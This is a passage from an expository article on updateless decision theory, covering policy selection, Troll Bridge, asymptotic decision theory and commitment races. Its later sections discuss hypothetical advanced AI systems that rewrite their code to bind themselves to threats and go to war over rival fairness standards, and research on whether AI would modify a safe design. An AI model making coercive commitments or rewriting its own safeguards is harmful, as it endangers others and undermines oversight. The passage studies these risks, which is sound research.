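which is highest when q = 1. Each percentage point of two-boxing removes $10,000 from the large box and adds an average of $10 from the small one. Always one-boxing pays $1,000,000, while one-boxing 95% of the time pays $950,050.

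### When should the agent choose its policy?

The agent must choose its policy late enough to have sensible beliefs, but before it learns the fact it should not act on. Demski called policy selection "a dirty trick" because it gives no principle for choosing f. He defended it because it solved more problems cleanly than any other such trick he knew of.

Counterfactual mugging shows the trade-off. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and asks the agent for money if the digit is even. The agent agrees to pay if it can't work out the digit by stage f(n). Choosing a slower-growing f makes the agent pay for digits that are easier to compute, but it then takes longer to reach sensible policies.

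This delay can be very long. If an inductor's first thousand stages are unreliable and f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent chooses its policy using unreliable beliefs until n reaches about 2^1000, a number with more than 300 digits. The proof that the agent eventually chooses well is therefore little reassurance about its choices in practice.

The right stage also depends on which axioms the inductor is given. In another of Demski's examples, someone builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it arbitrary goals. The creator examines the code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it does not yet know at stage f(n) whether it exists, it chooses to plant flowers, for the same reason that it one-boxes in ASP. But if its axioms already imply that it exists, choosing a policy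 earlier cannot restore the uncertainty that would lead it to plant them.

A reader, Stuart Armstrong, asked whether the agent could look for problems like ASP at the start and decide then how to handle them. Demski replied that an inductor's initial beliefs are not good enough to recognise such problems. Armstrong also suggested committing to ignore the harmful fact. Demski thought this would work in special cases but was too simple in general, since an agent often has to decide how to react to a fact, not just whether to ignore it.

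Years later, Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage. At stage f(f(n)), the agent would decide how to use its beliefs at stage f(n), which would determine how it uses its beliefs at stage n. If f is the base-2 logarithm and n = 1,048,576, the agent would make the first decision at about stage 4.

Demski answered that it would be better to find a way to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should set aside. An agent might give up control to beings that we do not think exist if it sets aside too many facts, or miss opportunities to cooperate if it sets aside too few.

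Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the problem, agreed that extra stages could help in particular cases. But the first stage would still make poor decisions, and someone would still have to choose how fast f grows. He argued that no general solution exists, because choosing a policy too early means having too little information and choosing too late means having too much. Finding the right moment would require already knowing which information to use. That knowledge could come only from thinking for a long time, which means updating on what one finds, or from initial beliefs that happened to be right.

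Soto's argument seems correct if we want one function f that works in every possible problem. It leaves open whether some functions work well in the problems an agent is likely to meet. Demski had also wondered whether one could prove anything about the best stage, and said he would be surprised if there were either a principled rule or no formal results at all.

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski draws a broader conclusion about what it means for an agent to consider acting differently. From outside, we can treat a decision problem as a function and see what happens when we put different agents into it, but an agent inside the problem sees only one situation. It can recover something like the outside view by returning to an early stage of its reasoning, though each stage gives a different version. Demski says that none of these versions is uniquely correct, although some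 have most of the properties we would want.

Another drawback is that the agent can't later replace its policy with a better one. This matters less if the policy can use later discoveries. For example, a policy could copy what the inductor later believes another policy would do. Demski thought this might make it possible to prove that a policy would never replace itself with another that runs equally fast. But someone would first have to show that the early reasoner chooses such a flexible policy. He would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to overturn its earlier choices.

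Paul Christiano, another reader, asked how policy selection differed from UDT2. Demski said that policy selection has a precise definition and is mostly, but not completely, updateless, to a degree set by f. He did not know of any problem that policy selection solves but UDT2 would be expected to fail.

### Why a proof-based agent cannot copy the method

A comment on *Predictable Exploration* explains why a proof-based agent cannot do the same thing by using a short proof search to choose a policy and a longer one to carry it out.

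Suppose the agent reasons in PA, and Omega reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Omega has less time than the agent, and fills the large box if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes.

The agent can win if it gives up almost all of its computing time, stopping so early that Omega can check its entire computation. The agent can then prove that if it one-boxes, there is a short proof that it does for Omega to find, and it will get the million. It does not need to know that Omega's axioms are sound. If its proof search finds no proof of a higher payoff, it one-boxes.

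This agent would do badly in problems that require more thought, so it needs a way to decide when to stop. It would have to prove that stopping now yields $1,000,000 and that continuing yields at most the contents of the small box. Two conditions must hold when it proves this.

- It must be early enough for the agent to prove that Omega could follow its reasoning if it acted now.
- It must be late enough for the agent to prove that Omega will not reach a false conclusion, so that the agent can rule out getting the money from both boxes.

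According to the comment, both conditions are very unlikely to hold at the same proof length, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Slepnev's program for the limited predictor problem avoids this difficulty because the predictor only runs the agent and does not use stronger axioms.

A logical inductor can learn to trust a stronger system without such a proof, so there may be a period when it trusts the predictor but has not yet computed the prediction. Policy selection requires such a period.

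### Policy selection and the Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. *Troll Bridge* credits the main results to Sam Eisenstat.

Demski's version for policy selection counts exploration as a bad reason to cross. Staying is worth 5, while crossing is worth 10 if the agent has chosen to cross and 0 if it crosses because it is exploring. The best policy is to cross, but Demski argues that the agent eventually stops choosing it.

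Let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0", and suppose that n is large.

1. Suppose the inductor has a proof of S by stage f(n). The agent then expects 0 from crossing and 5 from staying, so its chosen policy is to stay.
2. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0, so S is true.
3. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if S has a proof, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove S.
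4. Once the inductor has this proof by stage f(n), the agent refuses to cross except when it explores.

The agent refuses to cross because it has proved S, but S is true only because the agent refuses, and nothing else about the bridge makes it dangerous.

Making f grow more slowly only delays this result. In counterfactual mugging, Omega can always use a digit too hard to compute by stage f(n). The proof about the bridge does not get harder in this way, so the inductor eventually finds it as long as f(n) keeps growing.

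Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Christiano doubted it. Christiano suggested testing the case where a trader with 90% of the inductor's initial money bets in favour of crossing. Demski replied that if the inductor gives each statement a probability of 1 as soon as someone proves it, that trader will lose its money when the proof appears. He agreed that the argument needed more checking.

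*Troll Bridge* makes a similar claim about the standard agent based on a logical inductor. The agent may cross safely for a long time and then stop when it finds the proof. The post omits the derivation for this agent but gives one for an agent whose probabilities already respect every logical truth. That agent refuses to cross even if an explosion would lower its score by only a millionth of a point, because it is certain that crossing would cause one.

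One reader thought this refusal sensible, at least for an agent that crosses only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea. Such a proof would show that the agent's formal system is consistent, and only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. The reply was that an agent should not reject an action just because taking it would show that its reasoning is faulty. A chess player, for example, should work out where a move leads before calling it insane. Otherwise the player might reason in a circle, avoiding the move as insane when it seems insane only because they would avoid it.

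A later essay, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, suggests blocking the proof at its first step. An agent that has proved it gets 0 whenever it crosses could still expect a different payoff when it considers what would happen if it crossed. Policy selection can't use this answer as it stands, because policy selection evaluates policies with ordinary conditional expectations.

### Asymptotic decision theory

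Asymptotic decision theory (ADT), proposed in 2016, handles ASP differently. It gives the agent a finite list of *embedders*, functions that describe how its payoff would depend on its strategy. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) explains the method in three steps.

1. The agent puts itself into each embedder and checks whether the resulting payoff matches the payoff it expects in reality. It discards the embedders that fail this test.
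2. Among those that remain, it chooses the one that promises the highest payoff for the best available strategy.
3. It uses that strategy.

In the ASP example, the predictor fills the large box in proportion to the probability that the agent one-boxes. With the correct embedder, substituting "always one-box" changes both the action and the prediction, so the payoff is $1,000,000. If the agent learns to use this embedder, it settles on one-boxing. It doesn't need to explore, so it avoids being misled by sometimes two-boxing and finding a full box.

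An incorrect embedder might represent the large box as full whatever the agent does, and so assign a payoff of $1,001,000 to two-boxing. If the agent started to two-box for this reason, the predictor would learn to expect it and put less in the box, and the embedder would then fail the test.

The 2018 essay does not prove in general its conjecture that an ADT agent does as well as the best strategy in every embedder that keeps passing the test. It also reports a mistake in the original theory's proof of a related result. In one counterexample, a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes it expects an ADT agent not to take. An agent with a different theory can take the box with the money, while the ADT agent gets the empty one. This resembles the game in which someone punishes anyone who acts as an FDT agent does. A follow-up, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, uses a stricter test and proves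 the conjecture under additional conditions.

The list of embedders must be finite because the agent is optimistic. Suppose the agent gets an electric shock every time it presses a button. An infinite list could include one embedder on which the shocks stop after the first press, another on which they stop after the second, and so on. However many shocks the agent had received, the list would still include an embedder on which the next shock would be the last, so the agent would keep pressing.

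Policy selection doesn't need a list of embedders, because the early inductor estimates how payoffs depend on policies. It also pays in counterfactual mugging when the digit is hard enough to compute, whereas ADT doesn't pay. However, policy selection requires someone to choose f, and ADT does not.

### Results and criticisms from 2025

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when an agent would want to rewrite itself. The question interested them because of AI safety, since a safe design is of little use if the system will want to change it. They say an agent's properties *tile* if the agent has no reason to change them.

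For UDT 1.1, they assume that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification behaves outwardly like some policy that does not, so the two have the same expected utility. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

ASP can violate this assumption, because a slow predictor may be able to predict an agent that quickly rewrites itself as a one-boxer but not one that one-boxes after a long computation. The theorem therefore does not show that a UDT 1.1 agent facing ASP would have no reason to rewrite itself.

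Demski and colleagues were also dissatisfied with the result because UDT 1.1 chooses everything at once, so no earlier decision-maker has to trust a later one. They also proved a result for UDT 1.0, in which an agent trusts its later choices without knowing exactly what they will be. This needed several strong assumptions, one of which is like assuming that a chess player knows how good their next move will be before knowing what the move is.

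These theorems do not cover how an agent should reason while it is still computing. The paper treats this as a further problem and uses a modified version of counterfactual mugging to explain what a solution should do. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, and the agent sees several practice flips before the one that counts. If that flip lands heads, Omega asks for $10. If it lands tails, Omega decides whether to pay $100 based on what it thinks the agent would have done on heads.

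If Omega considers only what the agent would have done after seeing these same practice flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay, because without that evidence heads and tails are equally likely.

A UDT agent should use a piece of evidence when Omega's reasoning takes it into account, and ignore it otherwise. If we could extend this rule to computation, an agent in ASP could ignore the prediction while still using the mathematics it needs to understand the problem. It might then not need a fixed early stage for choosing its policy.

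Demski and colleagues do not yet have such a theory. One difficulty is deciding what should count as an observation when an agent learns by computing. If the agent's whole set of beliefs counts as the observation, a statement describing that set is too long for the inductor to have assigned it a probability. Eisenstat has proposed extra rules to extend the inductor's beliefs to such statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that these rules and other conditions would make a version of UDT 1.0 possible.

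*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, also from 2025, is more sceptical of the whole approach. It considers how early a standpoint an agent should choose its policy from. If the agent goes back to before it existed, it knows almost nothing about the world. If it also returns to its earlier beliefs about mathematics, one early mistake could make it follow a bad strategy forever, and the essay's author "would not build a robot that way".

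The essay favors an agent that starts with evidential decision theory and uses everything it currently knows to decide which commitments to make. This agent should do well in Newcomb-like problems it expects to face. In ASP, it would have to commit to one-boxing before it computed the prediction, while the predictor could still follow its reasoning. The essay acknowledges that an agent allowed to rewrite itself freely might do so as soon as it starts running, when it knows almost as little as the early reasoner in policy selection.

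Bad initial beliefs can also harm agents that update normally. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*, one participant worried that a UDT agent with a wide range of initial beliefs would obey the commands of imaginary gods. Another replied that an ordinary agent might also refuse to eat apples all its life, believing a god would reward it after death. The criticism still seems to apply more strongly to policy selection based on poor early beliefs, because an ordinary agent can act on better beliefs once it has them, while a policy-selection agent can do so only if its chosen policy allows it.

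Dai still considered ASP an open problem in 2023, six years after Demski proposed policy selection. He thought the obvious lesson was that an agent should be updateless about logical facts too, but said nobody knew how to achieve this without causing other problems.

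## What happens when both parties try to commit first?

An agent using policy selection gets the million in the agent-simulates-predictor problem (ASP) because it chooses its policy early and the predictor then reacts to that policy. The predictor loses nothing by going second, since it has no payoff of its own. A second agent with its own interests might also want to go first.

### Two agents that both choose early

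In the numbers game, where both players get nothing if their numbers add up to more than 10, the UDT agent simulated the human, predicted that the human would write 9, and so wrote 1. The agent seems to do better if it adopts the policy "write 9, whatever I find out" before it simulates the human. A human who knows about this policy does best by writing 1, so the agent gets $9.

If a second agent that reasons in the same way replaces the human, each agent expects the other to work out its policy and give the best reply to it. Both therefore adopt the policy of writing 9, the total is 18, and both get nothing. Each agent's expectation would have been correct if the other had waited. But for policy selection to work as it does in ASP, each agent would have to choose before the other, which is impossible.

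Suppose that two agents that both waited would agree on $5 each. The payoffs are then as follows, with A's first:

| | B commits to 9 | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A commits to 9 | $0, $0 | $9, $1 |
| A waits | $1, $9 | $5, $5 |

If A thinks that B will commit with probability q, committing is worth 9 × (1 − q) dollars to A, and waiting is worth q + 5 × (1 − q). Committing is better whenever q is below 0.8, so an agent can think its opponent will probably commit and still maximize its own expected payoff by committing too. If both commit with probability 0.8, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. Each then gets an average of $1.80, and both get nothing in 64% of games.

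### Demski's argument

In 2019, two years after he proposed policy selection, Abram Demski argued that UDT has no good way to deal with other agents like itself. In his argument, an updateless agent wants to decide how it will use information before it looks at that information, so it wants the option of choosing before anyone else. The option seems harmless, because an agent that chooses early can choose to wait.

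Being able to commit first is valuable against an agent that reacts to what it learns. In Chicken, a UDT agent can commit to driving straight, and an opponent that works this out will swerve. The UDT agent can also commit to never giving in to threats, which removes the other agent's reason to make them. In both cases the UDT agent's choice comes first in logical time, because the other agent takes it into account when deciding.

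Two UDT agents cannot both commit first, so each has to choose a policy without knowing the other's. Agents with other decision theories sometimes have to choose simultaneously too, but they can learn from how similar encounters turned out. A UDT agent chooses its policy as if it had not yet had that experience.

Each agent also wants to know how the other's behaviour depends on its own. Finding out takes computation, and an agent that computes for longer may discover what the other has chosen and then have to adapt to it. So each has a reason to choose sooner, even though it will know less.

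Choosing a policy is harder than choosing an act. A player in the numbers game has 11 possible acts, but 11^11 (about 285 billion) possible policies that specify a reply to each of the other player's 11 numbers. The policy must also be simple enough for the other agent to predict, or it will have no influence. Demski concluded that two agents choosing policies early face the same coordination problem as two agents choosing acts late, but with more options and less time to think.

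UDT coordinates well with itself, as in the game where two numbered copies must choose different options. Agents with different designs have no such guarantee. If agent 1 follows "A on 1, B on 2" and agent 2 follows "B on 1, A on 2", both choose A and get nothing, although either policy would have worked if both had followed it.

Demski compared this to moral theories that ask people to choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance, setting aside what they know about their own position. People who set aside everything they have learned may not even imagine the same veil. Their ordinary beliefs agree fairly well because they have lived in the same world, but behind the veil they set aside some of what they learned from it.

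### Commitment races

Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) describes a similar difficulty for what he calls consequentialists, agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. These agents do not care whether someone's past bad behaviour produced the options they now face.

*The Commitment Races problem* calls consequentialist agents both bullies and cowards. They will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and will themselves give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the others do, so they all want to commit as soon as possible.

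"First" here refers to logical time, not clock time. Each agent learns about the others as it reasons, and it yields to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. Two agents can both commit before either learns of the other's commitment, like two drivers in Chicken who both throw away their steering wheels.

Agents that only want to protect themselves can still end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but define bullying differently. One defines it as any demand above the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have received. The two systems meet years later and go to war.

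Suppose A and B are dividing $10, but A can keep at most $6. The Nash solution gives each of them $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A $3.75 and B $6.25, so each gets 62.5% of the most they could get. If A insists on the Nash solution and B on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, their demands total $11.25, which is more than there is to divide, even though each demand is fair by a recognised standard.

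One objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee this and commit to something better. Kokotajlo replies that the agent has a reason to think for longer, but that its wish to influence others makes it commit sooner than it otherwise should. It may therefore be less wise when it commits than the people who can see the danger now.

Kokotajlo also thought that the rarity of costly fights in human society was only limited reassurance, partly because people find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She could not have carried out the threat, but a program may be able to rewrite its own code so that it has to carry out its threats. He was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify much more work on them.

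Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) lists among its open problems that commitment races extend into logical time. This makes them harder to settle, because the agents can't tell who was first by comparing dates. A commitment made on a later date can come first in logical time if it is easier to predict. Suppose A thinks for a million steps on Monday, and B will follow a ten-step rule on Tuesday that always writes 9. A can work out B's rule on Monday and write 1, so B has in effect moved first because its rule takes so few steps.

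If A refused to use any mathematical discoveries, B's rule wouldn't influence it, but A also couldn't work out what its own policy would lead to.

### Could the agents learn what to expect from each other?

Demski's own response was that agents probably have to learn which equilibrium they are in. They could do this by playing many times or by working through similar games in their heads. In the numbers game, this should prevent both players from writing 9 forever, since a player who has learned to expect a 9 does better by writing 1.

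But learning does not settle how they divide the money. Any two whole numbers that add up to 10 form an equilibrium, so there are eleven ways to divide the full $10. If smaller versions of the game ended with A writing 9 and B writing 1, each has reason to expect the same next time. A player that foresees this can behave stubbornly in the early games to teach the other to give way, and the race to commit first starts again in those games.

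Demski noticed that even agents that search for proofs, such as FairBot, can behave as if they were learning. A standard method for calculating what such programs do works in rounds. It counts a statement as provable in a given round if the statement was true in every earlier round. The first round has no earlier rounds, so the opponent's cooperation counts as provable and FairBot cooperates. It keeps cooperating until its opponent defects and then defects in every later round, a strategy game theorists call "Grim Trigger". Two FairBots never defect against each other, but a single defection in an early round would permanently end their cooperation.

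Learning about other agents by computation is also a kind of updating, so an agent that does it gives up some of what made UDT attractive. Demski still thought agents should be updateless about ordinary observations, but he doubted this made sense for logical facts. He was uncomfortable treating the two so differently because he did not expect a clean division between them. He raised the possibility of an agent that learns when to act as an updateless agent would, instead of starting from a fixed prior.

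### Could a policy leave room for later revision?

An agent can commit early to a policy that leaves some decisions open, such as thinking for longer and then choosing. This protects it from some of its early mistakes, but an opponent that knows the policy can exploit it. If A will wait, work out B's number and then give the best reply, B should write 9. To protect itself, A has to decide early which later discoveries it will let change its mind, which requires knowing something about the agents it may meet.

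A reader of Kokotajlo's essay suggested that UDT makes early commitments unnecessary. When an agent faces a threat, it can work out what it would have committed to if it had thought of the situation beforehand with its present intelligence, and then do that.

Kokotajlo answered that "present intelligence" is hard to specify. It includes the knowledge that this threat, or others like it, is likely. If the imagined earlier agent has that knowledge, it may decide to give in, and people will then threaten it. If it lacks too much of what the agent now knows, it may commit to something foolish. This is the problem of choosing f in policy selection, made harder because other agents are adjusting their behaviour to the choice.

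In a later discussion, Kokotajlo suggested that an agent could keep thinking about bargaining in general, but put off thinking about what particular opponents might commit to until it had found a good strategy. The delay could give both sides time to become wiser. This approach works only if the agent can keep the two subjects apart and its opponents do not use the delay to commit.

Another proposal gives every commitment a compulsory waiting period. When it ends, each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can base this choice on what others have already decided. In the numbers game, two agents that had both announced 9 could then discover the clash and withdraw. Its proposer acknowledged that the waiting period would create new races, for example over who confirms first. The proposal also needs a way to enforce the waiting period, which is hard between agents that only reason about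 each other.

A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, at first claimed that an agent could resist such pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The post still claimed that if both sides commit and their demands overlap slightly, the method can keep the overlap from causing a disaster. Refusing to simulate the opponent would not have been enough in the numbers game anyway, because two agents that refuse can still both write 9.

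*Safe Pareto improvements* are also meant to limit the damage. They are changes to how agents settle a conflict that leave everyone at least as well off, whatever demands they would have made. For instance, the players in the numbers game could agree that each gets $1 if their total is too high. Each would have to choose its number as if a clash still paid nothing, since the smaller penalty might otherwise encourage larger demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026. These improvements make a failed bargain less harmful, but they don't determine which demands the agents should make.

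### Is any strategy best against every opponent?

Vladimir Slepnev replied to Demski that there is no best player of multiplayer games. The best strategy depends on who else is playing, and so does the best method for choosing a strategy. In the numbers game, writing 9 is best against an opponent that always writes 1, and writing 1 is best against an opponent that always writes 9. No decision theory can get the most money from both opponents without finding out which one it faces.

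Another item on Dai's list illustrates the same point. Suppose 90% of a population are UDT agents, the other 10% follow CDT, and nobody can tell them apart. Random pairs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. The UDT agents all choose alike, so they cooperate, because each expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if they all cooperate and 1 if they all defect. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If everyone followed CDT, everyone would get 1.

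Slepnev's reply shows that UDT is not unusual in losing to some opponents. Demski accepted this, but said he was not looking for a strategy that wins everywhere. An agent alone in an uncertain environment can still choose what is best given its uncertainty, and Demski found this a satisfying account of what it should do. He wanted a similar account that treats other agents as part of the environment, with no special rules for them. Standard game theory does not provide one, because it usually assumes that players already know which equilibrium they are in and does not explain how they found out.

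An agent could form beliefs about the kinds of opponents it is likely to meet and choose the best policy given those beliefs. In the example above, the value of q represents these beliefs. Kokotajlo pointed out that an agent has little reason to make aggressive commitments if it expects many opponents to resist exploitation no matter how much they lose by resisting. Another participant replied that the aggressive agents may also have committed early, for the same reason, and so may not back down when they meet resistance. Beliefs that would lead one agent to avoid conflict therefore do not help unless the other agent's beliefs are compatible with them.

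### Agents that predict each other consistently

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proves that some learning agents come to predict each other correctly. A standard Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to possible environments and treats its own behaviour as separate from them. The paper's "embedded" agents instead assign probabilities to whole universes that include the agent, so they also predict their own actions. An embedded agent treats its own action as evidence about what similar agents will do, and chooses as an evidential decision theorist would.

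Their main result for repeated games covers agents that play forever, see all past actions and know their own payoffs. It makes two assumptions about each agent's beliefs:

- **A grain of truth.** The beliefs give some positive weight to the universe the agent is actually in, including the way all the agents in it really behave.
- **A grain of uncertainty.** The beliefs give every finite sequence of actions a positive probability, so the agent can work out what to expect after any action, including one it will not take.

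Under these assumptions, the agents' predictions about future play become arbitrarily accurate after a finite time, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Each agent also chooses the best policy according to its own predictions. Meulemans and colleagues call this an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium".

Accurate predictions do not guarantee a good result. In one of their examples, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows at first that they are identical, so each assigns probability α to the other being a copy and 1 − α to the other's policy having been drawn independently from the same prior. Let m be the prior probability that such an independently drawn policy would have defected in every round so far against an opponent that also defected.

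After both agents have defected for several rounds, the odds that the opponent is a copy are α to (1 − α) × m, because a copy was certain to make the same moves and an independent opponent would have made them only with probability m. Cooperating instead of defecting gains 1 against a copy and loses 1 against an independent opponent. An agent therefore cooperates once it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be a copy, which happens when α > m/(1 + m).

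At the start m is 1, so the agents defect unless α is above one half. Over the rounds, m falls towards the prior probability of policies that would defect forever. If that probability is one half, the threshold for α falls towards one third. Agents with α = 0.4 eventually start to cooperate and never stop, while agents with α = 0.3 defect forever. In both pairs, the agents learn to predict each other, and only their initial beliefs determine whether they end up cooperating.

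The grain-of-truth assumption is hard to satisfy. A's beliefs must allow for B's actual policy, but that policy depends on B's beliefs about A, so changing either agent's beliefs may change the policy the other must allow for. Meulemans and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs exist for a very broad class of universes, but the agents need an oracle that no ordinary computer could provide. In one of their two constructions, all the agents must also share the same prior, and two separately designed agents in a commitment race cannot assume they do. Such agents may also bind themselves before they first meet, whereas the theorem applies to agents that can keep learning from each other for as long as they need.

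One of the paper's results allows agents to look different numbers of steps ahead and make different calculation errors, provided that every agent's planning horizon grows without limit and its errors shrink to zero. But the agents differ only in planning, and their predictions still come from exact Bayesian reasoning. Meulemans and colleagues note that further explicit reasoning would be redundant for an ideal agent of this kind, because its predictions already take full account of what it has observed. These theorems do not cover ASP, which depends on one party being able to compute something that the other cannot.
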